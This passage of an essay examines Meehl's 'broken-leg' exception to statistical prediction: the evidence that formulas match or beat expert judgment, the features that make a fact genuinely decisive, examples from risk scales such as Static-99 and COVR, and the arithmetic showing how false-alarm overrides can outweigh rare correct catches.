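# The broken-leg exception: whether people catch the rare decisive facts a formula omits

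## Meehl's example and the argument drawn from it

The broken-leg exception is a concession that the American psychologist Paul Meehl made in the 1950s, while arguing that statistical formulas predict human behaviour at least as well as trained experts do. He granted that a person may rightly set aside a good formula after learning a rare, decisive fact that it omits. His example was a regular cinema-goer who has just broken a leg.

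Meehl offered the broken leg as a concession, but it has since become a standard argument for keeping a person in charge wherever a score guides a decision, in courts, hospitals, banks and welfare offices. Its proponents say that the score may be right on average, but only a person will spot an exception like the broken leg. The argument depends on several claims about people and formulas, and Meehl was confident of only some of them.

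### Formula and human judgment

The psychologist Theodore Sarbin had first-term grades forecast in two ways for 162 freshmen who entered the arts college at the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939. A clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude score into an equation fitted to an earlier group of students. Separately, one of five university counsellors, four of whom held doctorates, predicted the same student's grades on an eight-point scale. The counsellor had the clerk's two numbers, an interviewer's notes, the student's results on a vocational interest test, a personality inventory and further aptitude tests, and an eight-page form the student had filled in. The counsellor also met the student before classes began.

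The clerk used a formula, meaning any fixed rule, from a points table to a trained model, that turns a set list of recorded facts into a prediction. The older literature calls this actuarial or statistical prediction. The counsellor used human judgment, meaning a prediction a person makes by thinking about the case, which the older literature calls clinical prediction even when no clinic is involved. The counsellor's private information was anything the counsellor could see about a student that the equation could not take into account, such as how the student came across in conversation.

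The forms, extra tests and interview did not make the counsellors' forecasts more accurate than the equation's. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces the results from Meehl's book as correlations between forecast and actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the women, the counsellors reached .69 and the equation .70. For the men, the counsellors reached .35 and the equation .45. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly. But Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, called the gap among the men significant and put it at 8% of the variance in grades. With only 73 men in the sample, the earlier reading looks safer.

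Formulas and people differ in how they combine facts, but a formula can use impressions as well as numbers. The facts it omits therefore depend on what its maker chose to include. Grove and Meehl describe Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from social histories and psychiatric examinations, and some were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral". Wittman set the weights by judgment. The scale was right about 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists were right about 52%. For the 139 patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

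### Professor X and the cinema

Meehl told the broken-leg story in the 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, recalling an example from the 1954 book. A sociologist has an equation for predicting who will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives Professor X a probability of .90. Then a doctor reports that the professor has broken a leg, and the sociologist should obviously drop the .90. The equation has no term for broken legs because none of the 750 people whose records were used to build and check it had a broken leg.

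A broken-leg fact is a rare, verifiable and nearly decisive fact that the formula omits. Someone overrides the formula when they act on such a fact and replace the formula's prediction with their own.

The base rate of a fact or an outcome is how common it is in the whole group of cases. A sample of 750 people gives little information about a very low base rate. If one person in 250 had a leg in plaster on any given night, about one sample of that size in twenty would include nobody with a broken leg. One or two such people would not have helped the sociologist much either, because they are too few to support a reliable weight in the equation. The sociologist can still use the fact, because everybody knows how a broken leg affects a person's plans for the evening.

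Retellings have changed the details. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, in a 1989 review in the journal *Science*, left out the professor and the probability, and described a formula that predicts weekly cinema attendance but fails for someone in a cast with a fractured femur. Grove and Meehl restored Professor X, lowered the probability to .84, set the cinema trip on a Friday and specified a hip cast. The surgeon Atul Gawande, in his 2002 essay collection *Complications*, wrote of an unnamed person who might go to a film in the next week and is "laid up with a broken leg".

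All three versions omit the 750 people, which changes the lesson. In 1957 the formula lacked the fact because its sample was too small to contain it, a problem that more data could in principle fix. Gawande instead describes an "infinite range" of exceptional events that no formula can take into account, and gives this as the reason doctors trust their instincts over formulas. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had also called the range infinite, though they allowed that a formula could in theory accommodate rare events. Whether the gap comes from sample size or from formulas as such matters a good deal when the formula can process text.

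### The record that makes the exception matter

People need a special reason to override a formula because they mostly don't predict better than formulas do. Meehl's 1954 book collected between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strict one was about relevance, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl report that the remaining comparison's statistics were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it a tie.

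The larger count is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which Grove and Meehl summarised in 1996 and Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covers 617 comparisons from 136 studies, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violation, job training and bankruptcy. Grove's team counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly a hit rate of 60% against 50%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, people did better in 8, and 64 were ties.

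Most of the studies gave the experts all the information the formula had and more, and none gave the formula more than the experts. The team had hoped to find an area where experts reliably outperform the formula, but the 8 studies where experts did better had no field or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those 8 results to a combination of chance and the experts' extra information.

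A second meta-analysis, from 2006, covered only predictions by mental health practitioners and drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, found by searching 56 years of research. The formulas were somewhat more accurate than the practitioners overall, and 13% more accurate in the most stringent set of studies. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on Meehl's work, concluded that his 1954 reading of the evidence "has stood up extremely well".

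Nearly half of Grove's studies were ties, so the formulas' advantage is limited. Grove and Meehl recommend using a formula that is "at least as good" as human judgment partly because formulas are usually cheaper. The gap may be smaller still in medical diagnosis. In the limited studies that compare the two directly, prediction rules have rarely beaten doctors' judgment, and the differences seem to come largely from where each sets the threshold for calling a patient ill.

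Hit rates can also mislead, because they depend on the base rate of the outcome. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the oldest comparison in the literature in 1928. For each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, he counted how many of 21 background factors pointed towards success. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would succeed on parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also left out an unknown number of doubtful cases. Someone who knew nothing about the parolees and predicted success for all of them would be right exactly as often as parolees succeed, so a high hit rate on predicted successes is not much of an achievement if most men succeed.

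Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the base rate. It is the chance that a score ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a risk score has an AUC of 0.7, then in seven out of ten pairs of one parolee who reoffends and one who does not, the one who reoffends has the higher score.

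The AUC is poorly suited to rare facts, though. Suppose one in every 250 people who stay at home tonight has a broken leg. If a formula for predicting cinema visits were changed to rank all of them last, its AUC would rise by at most 0.004. A formula can therefore have an excellent AUC and still predict badly for people with broken legs, and most studies would be too noisy to detect an improvement on the cases Meehl had in mind.

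### What the record implies about exceptions

Grove and Meehl state the case for exceptions more forcefully than many of its defenders do. They argue that a rare fact shouldn't be dismissed for being rare, because it matters a great deal to the patient it applies to. They add that there may be very many different rare facts, which together apply to a sizable share of patients.

Their answer relies on arithmetic. On yes-or-no predictions, the expert and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, and exactly one of them is right when they disagree. If experts were right in most of the disagreements, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not, so experts must usually be wrong when they go against the formula.

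That argument is valid, but it lumps all disagreements together, a problem Grove and Meehl recognized. An expert may depart from the formula because of something special about the case, or because the expert weighs the ordinary facts badly and inconsistently. Disagreements of the second kind could hide the benefit of the first. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree on 100 cases. In 10 of them the expert has spotted a broken leg and is right. In the other 90 the expert has weighed the same facts differently, and is right in 30. The expert is then right in 40 cases and the formula in 60, so the expert looks clearly worse. But someone who followed the formula everywhere except in those 10 cases would be right in 70, better than either. An expert whom critics had persuaded to ignore broken legs, but who otherwise kept the same habits, would be right in only 30.

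These numbers are invented, and in 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that could supply real ones. They considered this a very important research question. The comparisons they had pooled could not settle it, because the experts in those studies may not have seen the formula's prediction and so may not have been overriding it.

One of the studies in Meehl's 1954 book came closer. Melton had fourteen counsellors predict the grades of 543 freshmen, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. Counsellors who knew the equation's forecast tended to be less accurate than the equation alone. The result was of borderline significance, and the counsellors were graduate students, so it is only weak evidence against the expectation that a person who has a formula will improve on it.

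### The limit Meehl set, and the argument people make now

Meehl's 1957 article advises people to use their heads in place of the formula very seldom, and only in situations "as clear as a broken leg". Meehl also set out four features that make a broken leg so clear, and few facts about human beings have all of them. In their 1996 article, Grove and Meehl say that if research did show that experts gain from acting on clear exceptions, experts should be trained to accept that the formula usually does better than they do, and to set a high threshold for going against it.

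People who make the argument now tend to leave out the threshold. Gawande is candid about how this happens in medicine. After giving the broken-leg story as the doctors' reason for trusting their instincts, Gawande describes two patients with abdominal pain, neither of whom fitted the pattern for appendicitis. The first, a woman of 39, had no fever or nausea and was even hungry, but she had a high white cell count and "just looked sick". Gawande recommended surgery, and the surgeons found appendicitis. The second, aged 65, had nearly the same story, the same laboratory findings and, Gawande thought, the same look. This patient's appendix was normal, and the problem was diverticulitis, an infection of the colon that usually needs no operation.

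A look of sickness is much less clear-cut than a leg in plaster. It takes a practised eye to see, and in one of the two cases it was misleading. Gawande ends up doubtful about the instinct and asks how often it leads doctors astray. A false exception occurs when a person treats a fact as decisive although the formula's prediction was still the better bet. At the bedside it feels exactly like a real exception, and later research suggests that people claim far too many exceptions.

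So the step from Professor X to "keep a human in charge" is longer than it looks. Written out, it needs something like these five premises:

1. Some cases contain a decisive fact that the formula has no place for.
2. The person in charge will notice that fact when it is there.
3. The same person can tell it apart from facts that only look decisive.
4. Allowing that person to override the formula therefore makes predictions more accurate overall.
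5. No automatic system could do the same job.

The cinema story shows that such facts exist, which hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't show how often people find them, because the doctor announces the fracture and nobody has to pick it out of a thick file. The story also leaves out other things the doctor might have mentioned, such as a cold or a quarrel at home, that would have tempted the sociologist to abandon a good .90 prediction.

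There is also a trade-off between noticing exceptions and discriminating real ones from false ones. An official who overrides the formula at the slightest hint will miss few broken legs but spoil many sound predictions, while one who almost never overrides will do the reverse. Overall accuracy improves only if overriding prevents more errors than it adds, and a single vivid rescue cannot show that. Grove and Meehl think defenders of judgment remember the formula's mistakes they could have prevented and forget the ones they would have added.

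The claim about automatic systems could be false even if people were superb at spotting exceptions. The exceptions would then still matter, but they would no longer be a reason to keep a person involved in the decision. In 1957 the claim hardly needed stating, because formulas used only a handful of numbers. By 1996 Grove and Meehl were pointing out that anything people can record in a document can be coded for a formula, even the adjectives in a nurse's notes, though somebody first had to decide which adjectives to count. A text-reading AI, usually a large language model, predicts directly from notes, reports and interviews without anyone deciding beforehand what to count, and it could read the doctor's note about Professor X.

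## What makes a fact a genuine broken leg

How much the argument's first premise supports depends on how strictly one defines "decisive". If looking sick is enough, almost every case contains a decisive fact and almost any override can be excused. Meehl used the word strictly, and each of the broken leg's four features rules out a different kind of error.

### The four features

Anyone can check a genuine broken-leg fact. A fracture, for example, shows on an X-ray, and two doctors will read the image the same way.

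A genuine broken leg is a fact that predicts the outcome almost perfectly, and the link is supported by a huge number of undisputed cases. For example, psychologists of every school agree that people in hip casts don't go to the movies as usual.

A fresh fracture also keeps Professor X at home whether the professor is old or young, shy or sociable, mad about films or indifferent to them. Few predictors of human behaviour depend so little on other facts. *The Classification of Violence Risk* (2006) describes COVR, a program that estimates how likely a psychiatric patient is to be violent in the months after leaving hospital. Its later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, because its makers expected a fact that matters for one patient to be irrelevant for another. Finding these dependencies took a lot of data. Monahan (2006), one of the makers, reports that the team assessed over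 1,000 patients on 134 possible risk factors and followed them for twenty weeks. A clinician who weighs an unusual fact during a meeting has to guess how its importance depends on the patient's other facts.

Finally, the prediction needs no doubtful theory. "Broken bones stop people from walking" is a theory of a sort, but nobody disputes it.

### Using a fact that the data never contained

It may seem odd that the sociologist can drop the .90 so confidently when the equation's data included no broken legs at all.

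Meehl explains that a broken leg belongs to a wider class of injuries and illnesses that immobilise people, and that going to the cinema belongs to a wider class of activities that require mobility. Everybody has a great deal of experience with both classes. Personnel officers and insurers use "experience tables", which list how often past cases of each kind turned out one way or the other. Meehl suggests that we all carry a subjective experience table for immobilised people, so nobody needs to publish one.

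So the sociologist who abandons the equation is still predicting from past frequencies. These frequencies are remembered rather than written down, but they are based on many more cases than the equation is. This account of the exception is much less romantic than the one Gawande's doctors give.

The same reasoning covers an extreme case in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, by the philosophers Bishop and Trout. A colleague of theirs in psychology had built a formula for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse would reoffend. Asked about broken legs, the colleague conceded that one should always correct the formula if it gives a dead person more than a zero chance of reoffending. That correction is right even if the formula's data include no one who has died. Bishop and Trout accept a fact as a reason to override a formula only when there are "documented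 reasons (not merely easy causal stories)" for thinking it is a powerful predictor. Without such reasons, they advise people to resist overriding well beyond the point where resistance feels sensible.

### Patient Jones

Meehl paired the cinema example with a clinical one. A formula gives a patient called Jones a probability of .75, but the staff doubt it because they have inferred that Jones has a problem with mother-figures.

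Jones's problem with mother-figures has none of the four features of a broken leg. Nobody can check for it as a radiographer checks for a fracture, because the staff inferred it from things Jones said or did, and other staff might infer something else. Its link to the outcome is loose and isn't supported by a large body of agreed experience. Its effect presumably depends on who treats Jones and on the rest of Jones's character. The inference also relies on a contested theory about how feelings towards a mother carry over to other people.

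Suppose, using invented numbers, that patients who really have the problem do well in therapy 40% of the time, that other patients do well 75% of the time, and that the staff are right in 60% of the cases where they think a patient has the problem. Jones's chance of doing well is then 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.54. He is still more likely than not to do well, even though the staff may have found something important. For the professor, if the doctor who reports the fracture is right 99% of the time, and one person in fifty with a broken leg goes to the cinema anyway, the probability of going drops from 0.90 to about 0.03.

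Bishop and Trout recall that people long believed, wrongly, that maternal rejection caused autism in infants. The evidence was that parents of autistic children could readily remember times when they had not been accepting of the child, as presumably most parents could.

Bishop and Trout allow experts to override a formula based on a theory if the theory has proved reliable, especially if it draws attention to something the formula leaves out. Their examples come mostly from medicine. One formula predicts the extent of prostate cancer from the patient's age, a blood test, a tissue score and a scan, and doctors understand very well why three of those four work. A specialist with that sort of knowledge may sometimes beat the formula. Bishop and Trout expect the advantage to be temporary, since someone can usually build the specialist's knowledge into a better formula.

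### Why the probability for Jones alone does not settle it

The staff could reply that .75 describes a class of patients, while they know far more about Jones than the formula takes in. Meehl took the point seriously and drew on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between two meanings of "probability". One is a relative frequency, such as the share of patients with a given score who do well. The other is inductive probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a statement. The evidence about Jones includes the .75 and everything the staff have noticed, so the inductive probability that Jones will do well can easily differ from .75. Someone who could calculate that probability ought to prefer it.

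Nobody can calculate the inductive probability of what comes up in a case conference, because Carnap worked with very simple artificial languages and no one has a procedure for applying his measures there. The staff estimate it in their heads, and two clinicians with the same file may well reach different estimates. Whether to follow these estimates or the formula then depends on how often each turns out to be right, which is again a relative frequency.

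Grove and Meehl concede a related difficulty, known in statistics as the reference class problem. There may be a real probability specific to Jones, but nobody knows it, and the proportion used to estimate it depends on the category Jones is put in. Suppose 300 of 400 patients with Jones's scores did well. Nine of the 400, like Jones, also had a troubled history with their mothers, and five of those nine did well. The nine resemble Jones more closely, but five out of nine is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 20% to about 85%, so the staff learn very little from the closer match. A broken leg avoids this problem because the class of people with broken legs, though narrow, is enormous.

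Grove and Meehl also reject the claim that group figures are irrelevant to a unique person. They imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers, one loaded with a single round and the other with five. The prisoner will play only once, so there is no long run, but nobody would conclude that the choice of revolver makes no difference.

### Five other reasons for overruling a formula

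People also go against a formula for other reasons, some of them good, and they tend to call them all broken legs. The label matters because different reasons need different remedies, and most of those remedies involve fixing the formula or its inputs rather than trusting the person's prediction.

Many of the facts people bring up are ordinary predictors that the formula's makers left out. American courts argue about such facts when a state wants to confine a sex offender in a psychiatric hospital after the prison sentence ends. Evaluators in these cases commonly use the Static-99, a ten-item scale, or its revision, the Static-99R. In *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues (2010) argue that evaluators should also weigh "salient clinical factors" such as sexual sadism, and they treat strangling a victim as a warning sign. Their example is an invented Mr X, aged 62,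 whose record includes rape and strangulation.

Abbott (2011), in *Throwing the Baby Out With the Bath Water*, worked through the numbers for Mr X. A score of 4 on the Static-99R corresponds to a five-year reoffending rate of 20.1%, even in the high-risk comparison group. The legal threshold is usually a risk above 50%. An evaluator who raises the estimate to that level because of strangulation and sadism has multiplied it by about 2.5, and no method exists for determining whether the right multiplier is 2.5, 1.2 or 1.

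Using a wider class, as the sociologist did, does not help this evaluator. Abbott knew of no research showing that strangling several victims raises the risk of reoffending. Pooled studies had found no significant relation between sexual reoffending and either the degree of force an offender used or injury to the victim. A study that measured sadism directly found no relation either. In the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a twelve-item scale built from the records of over 600 men at a Canadian maximum-security hospital, injury to the victim even lowers the score, as Monahan reports. Those men had all faced serious criminal charges, so the finding does not make injuring people a good sign in general, but it does make injury a poor way to tell which of such men will be violent again. Few people would have guessed that from a vivid case file. But Abbott goes too far in wanting courts to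 disallow any testimony about clinical risk factors outside the scale. Taken literally, that could exclude evidence of a prisoner's paralysis as well as the strangling.

A wrongly entered input is a different matter, because the formula already has a place for the fact. *The Classification of Violence Risk* gives the example of a patient who denies using alcohol or drugs, although the previous evening's chart records a very high blood alcohol level. Another patient denies ever having been arrested, but the file contains assessments of fitness to stand trial on felony charges. COVR's makers advise the clinician to ask the patient about the contradiction. If that doesn't resolve it, the clinician should enter the answer as missing rather than substitute a personal view, partly because clinicians who hunt for lies may also reject true answers. The program combines ten models and can run on five,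 so some answers can be missing. Someone still has to notice the error, as staff at a child-abuse hotline had to when their tool showed mistaken scores. Once the right value is entered, though, the formula's prediction may be good.

A formula can also be wrong because the whole population has changed. The Static-99's original reoffending rates came from men released in Canada and Britain, largely in the 1970s, and by 2009 its developers had found that the rates no longer held. For Mr X, the old table gives a 39% chance of reoffending within five years, a later table gives 27%, and a correction for men over 60 gives 9.1%. Sreenivasan and colleagues count this against relying on the scale alone, and a judge who hears only one of those numbers would be misled. But an outdated table is wrong about everyone with that score, so its error doesn't help an evaluator identify the exceptions among them.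 Bishop and Trout think that keeping a formula up to date often matters more than working out when to override it.

A formula can become less accurate when it is used on new patients, even without any social change. When COVR's developers tested the program on new samples, they expected 1% of the low-risk group and 64% of the high-risk group to be violent. Under a strict definition of violence, the rates were 9% and 35%. Clinicians will reasonably object that a formula built elsewhere may not fit their own patients. Grove and Meehl answer that clinicians also developed their habits of judgment elsewhere, through their training and with other patients, and that a clinic can check the formula by having a clerk count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

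Some disagreements with a formula have nothing to do with prediction. A psychiatrist may accept that a patient has an 8% chance of becoming violent and still refuse a discharge, because a violent attack would be so much worse than another fortnight in hospital. COVR's makers allow for such judgments. Their program sorts patients into five classes, with risks of 1%, 8%, 26%, 56% and 76%, and lets each hospital choose the labels, such as "Discharge must be approved by Dr Smith" for the top class. How sure a person must be before overriding the formula also depends on how bad each of the two kinds of mistake would be. But that judgment applies to every patient with the same score. If the psychiatrist thinks 8% is too high, the hospital should change its threshold rather than make an exception for one patient.

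The remaining ground is the one most like a broken leg, and it is part of the formula. The Cornell Index, a psychiatric questionnaire first used to screen American recruits during the Second World War, works mostly by counting unhealthy answers. In *The Valuation of the Cornell Index with Freshman Students*, Mann (1949) tried the later hundred-question version at Michigan State College and describes twelve "stop" questions in it. Anyone who gives the wrong answer to one of these should have an interview, whatever their total. The total alone would miss many people, since a threshold of 23 unhealthy answers picked out only half of the men with known disturbances in the authors' own test of the index.

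A stop item is a broken-leg rule written in advance, so a person who halts the process because of one is following the formula. The stop item also leads to an interview, a milder response than reversing the prediction.

The range of possible events may be infinite, but Meehl's own account of the fracture suggests that a much shorter list of stop items could cover them in wide classes. One question, whether the person is physically able to go out tonight, covers the fracture, the hip operation and the coma. For a formula that predicts reoffending, the obvious question is whether the person is alive. Bishop and Trout recommend building proven exceptions into the formula as long as it stays simple enough for people to use. The argument for using a person applies to the facts that no wide class anticipates, and there are probably fewer of these than "infinite" suggests.

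### Four hard cases

Suppose a formula gives a defendant a 95% chance of appearing in court on Thursday, but on Wednesday night the judge learns that the defendant is unconscious in intensive care, and the hospital confirms it by phone. All four features are present, so the judge should expect the defendant to miss the hearing. But courts use such formulas to decide whom to release before trial, where the worry is that the defendant will run away. Being in intensive care is no evidence of that, so the judge should postpone the hearing and leave the release decision unchanged. A routine outpatient appointment on the same morning would be a much weaker fact, since the defendant could move it.

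In the next case, a pension office has a formula that gives a pensioner a 98% chance of still qualifying for payments. An anonymous letter then arrives, claiming that the pensioner died in the spring. Death would settle the question, but such letters can come from feuding relatives or from people who have mixed up two neighbours. A clerk who stops the pension because of the letter is treating a report as a fact. The clerk should first check the register of deaths, which takes minutes. The report from Professor X's doctor needed no such check, because a doctor's word about a fracture is nearly as reliable as the X-ray.

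The third case is Mr X, to whom Sreenivasan and colleagues also gave diabetes and severe leg pain that limits how far he can move. Going to the cinema requires mobility, but sexual violence may not. In the invented history, Mr X's last offence was an attack on his landlady, with whom he had begun a relationship, and he could have committed it despite his leg pain. The same physical limitation can be decisive for one outcome and only suggestive for another. Paralysis from the neck down would be a decisive fact that the scale omits. Mr X's age doesn't justify departing from the scale either, because the revised version already adjusts for it and an evaluator who considered it again would count it twice. An evaluator who wants to confine him can cite his sadism, and one who wants to release him can cite his legs and his diligence in treatment. Each will feel that the scale has omitted the decisive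 fact.

The hardest case is the prisoner with a low score who says they intend to reoffend. According to Monahan's lists of their contents, neither the VRAG nor the HCR-20, a guide made up of twenty ratings, has an item for this. An article on the medical news site MDedge counts a clearly stated threat among the obvious signs of violence that the HCR-20 leaves out. It also reports that the guide's developers think relying on the score alone "may be unreasonable, unethical, and illegal". COVR's makers say that a low-risk patient who makes a convincing threat might call for more caution than the score suggests.

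An announcement still falls short of Meehl's standard. A guard can verify that the prisoner said it, but nobody can verify the intention. People make far more threats than they carry out, and how much a threat means depends on who made it, to whom and in what state, so the link between threat and violence is neither near-perfect nor independent of other facts. Some formulas also already count part of this information. COVR's risk factors include violent fantasies, so a patient who talks of harming people may have a higher score because of it.

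The sensible response to the remark is therefore to halt and find out more, as with a stop question on the Cornell Index, rather than to ignore it or to discard the low score and predict a crime. If the prisoner has named a victim, written down a plan and arranged for a weapon, staff can check each of those facts, and together they come much closer to a genuine broken leg. COVR's makers want a clinician to review every score for reasons of this kind, although they leave the score unchanged and admit that the review could make predictions better or worse.

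## How rare facts and false alarms decide whether overrides help

A little arithmetic shows how selective officials have to be if their overrides are to prevent more errors than they add.

### Right more often than not

Meehl worked out what would justify overriding the formula for a patient, Jones, whose .75 chance of doing well amounts to a prediction of success. Staff who predict failure are claiming that something they have noticed puts Jones in a smaller class of patients, fewer than half of whom do well. If more than half did well, predicting success for everyone in that class would still be right more often than predicting failure.

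Of 100 patients with Jones's score, about 75 will do well and 25 won't. If the staff pick 20 of them at random as exceptions, about 5 of the 20 will fail, so the staff will fix 5 predictions and spoil 15. To fix more than they spoil, they need at least 11 failures among the 20, more than twice the rate they would get by chance. For a .90 prediction, like Professor X's, they would need more than five times the chance rate, and for a .95 prediction more than ten times.

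On yes-or-no predictions, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only if they are right more than half the time. A fact can matter a great deal without justifying an override. The staff's inference about Jones, for example, still left a .54 chance of doing well, so overriding a prediction of success was more likely to be wrong than right.

### A hundred thousand cases

To work out in advance whether overrides will pay, one needs four quantities:

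- b is how common broken-leg facts are. It counts only facts that contradict the formula, since a fracture changes nothing for someone whom the formula already expects to stay at home.
- h is the catch rate, the share of those cases in which somebody notices the fact and acts on it.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary cases that somebody overrides as if they contained a broken-leg fact.
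- p is the formula's accuracy on ordinary cases.

Assume for now that a broken-leg fact always reverses the outcome. The formula is then wrong in every such case, and each catch adds one correct prediction. In an ordinary case the formula is right with probability p, and a person who reverses it is right with probability 1 − p. Each false alarm therefore costs p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, correct predictions on average. If p is 0.9, ten false alarms spoil nine good predictions and fix one by accident, a net loss of eight. The average gain per case from allowing overrides is

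b·h − (1 − b)·f·(2p − 1)

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year and 0.2% of them, or 200, contain a broken-leg fact. The formula is right in 90% of ordinary cases. The staff catch 90% of the broken legs, which is probably generous, so they make 180 catches. If they raise false alarms in 0.1% of the 99,800 ordinary cases, they lose a net total of about 80 correct predictions and finish about 100 ahead of the formula alone. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, they still make 180 catches but lose about 798 correct predictions and finish about 618 behind.

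They break even when they raise false alarms in about 0.23% of ordinary cases, or one in 444. That produces about 225 false alarms, of which 22 or 23 happen to be right. Counting the 180 catches, half of their overrides are right, as Meehl's requirement implies.

Ordinary cases outnumber broken legs by 499 to 1 in this agency, so even if someone catches nine broken legs in ten and wrongly flags one ordinary case in a hundred, only 180 of their 1,178 overrides, about 15%, would involve a real broken leg.

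Catching more of the rare decisive facts can't make up for the predictions lost to false alarms. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add 20 correct predictions, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would save about 719. A manager with limited time for training should therefore use it to reduce false alarms.

The same calculation can show how many broken legs an office must catch to break even at a given override rate. Plenty of offices override a tenth of their formula's scores. If the formula is 90% accurate on ordinary cases, such an office breaks even only if it catches broken legs in 4.4% of all cases, about 25 times as often as the agency's staff do.

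### How much there is to gain

Staff who caught every broken leg and never raised a false alarm would increase the agency's accuracy from 89.82% to 90.02%. The gain cannot exceed b, the share of cases with a broken-leg fact.

So it matters a lot whether Grove and Meehl were right that many different rare facts might add up to a sizable group. If all the kinds of broken leg together made up 5% of cases, and the other numbers stayed the same, the staff could raise false alarms in many more ordinary cases, up to about 5.9%, before their overrides did more harm than good.

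The formula's accuracy limits how common broken-leg cases can be, though. If the formula is wrong in every broken-leg case but right in 90% of all cases, broken legs can't make up more than 10% of cases. They could reach 10% only if they caused every one of the formula's mistakes, and none came from luck or from ordinary facts the formula measures badly. Someone watching for a hundred kinds of exception will presumably also raise more false alarms.

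Broken legs also look more common if we relax the assumption that the fact always reverses the outcome. A fact that only shifts the odds is easier to find, but each catch adds fewer correct predictions. If the override is right in 60% of the cases with the fact, a catch adds an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 correct predictions. The agency's 180 catches would then add 36, and a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,200 ordinary cases would cancel them.

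The cost of a false alarm depends on how sure the formula is. Keeping the agency's 0.2% of broken legs and 90% catch rate, but changing the formula's accuracy, gives these figures:

| Accuracy on ordinary cases | Correct predictions lost per false alarm | False alarms that cancel one catch | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 10 | 1.8% (1 in 55) |
| 70% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.45% (1 in 222) |
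| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.23% (1 in 444) |
| 99% | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.18% (1 in 543) |

A formula's predictions are also more reliable for some people than for others. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the computer scientist Recht (2025) reports results for the highest and lowest scores on Burgess's count of favourable factors among Illinois parolees. Of the 68 men with at least 16 of the 21 factors in their favour, one reoffended. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. A psychiatrist who spotted every exception could correct only one prediction among the 68, and predicting failure for a man in that group without good reason would lose 0.97 of a correct prediction on average. Predicting success without good reason for a man in the group with fewer than five would lose 0.52.

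False alarms also do less harm as a formula goes out of date. Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they stop working well within years. Staff overrides of an old formula may therefore do little harm, but an agency would do better to fix the formula.

### When a missed broken leg costs ten times as much

Counting correct predictions treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a broken leg is ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the agency's 180 catches offset 1,800 ordinary mistakes, and the break-even false-alarm rate rises tenfold to about 2.3%, or one ordinary case in 44. Staff who raise false alarms in 1% of ordinary cases then do better than the formula by the equivalent of about 1,000 ordinary mistakes, although they still make 618 more mistakes in total.

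This is a good argument for generous overriding, but it depends on why the harm is ten times greater. Sometimes the fact the formula omits is what makes the error more harmful. A benefits office that stops payments to people who miss appointments does more harm to a claimant who was in hospital with a stroke than to one who forgot. A formula that records only the missed appointment gives the same result for both, so the office has good reason to accept some false alarms in order to find the strokes.

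In other cases, such as violent attacks, the harm comes from the outcome itself, so the hospital should include it in the threshold it uses for every patient. If an attack is ten times as bad as a needless stay, the hospital should keep in anyone whose risk exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The psychiatrist who refused to discharge a patient with an 8% risk must have thought an attack was at least 11.5 times as bad as a needless stay.

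### Facts whose meaning nobody knows beforehand

The agency's 0.2% was an assumption. In *The Value of Context*, the economists Iakovlev and Liang (2024) ask how much a person can expect to gain from explaining unusual circumstances to a human evaluator. They open with Gawande's version of the broken leg, and their answer is mostly discouraging.

In Iakovlev and Liang's model, a set of yes-or-no facts describes each person and determines their true state, such as how ill a patient is. An algorithm sees a large share of these facts, the same ones for everybody. A human evaluator sees a much smaller share but can learn different facts about each person, as doctors do when they follow up on a patient's answers. Both also see a few standard facts, such as test results. Iakovlev and Liang favour the human by assuming that the conversation always brings out the facts that most help the person being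 evaluated. The value of context is the gain from this ideal conversation over knowing only the standard facts.

Their main theorem is that the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. They assume that nobody knows in advance what the non-standard facts mean, so a patient has no more reason to mention sleep than religion and doesn't know whether sleeping badly is a good or bad sign. They also assume that adding facts makes the relation between the facts and the truth more complicated without making people easier to predict.

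This surprising result occurs because a longer list gives the evaluator more selections of facts to choose from, but the differences between the resulting estimates shrink faster. If there are 20 non-standard facts and the evaluator can learn up to two, there are 211 possible selections. After learning two facts, the evaluator still doesn't know the other 18, which can combine in 262,144 ways, and the best estimate is an average over all of those combinations. If the values are independent, such an average typically differs from the overall mean by no more than about 1/512 of the spread between individuals, and picking the best of the 211 selections only roughly triples that difference.

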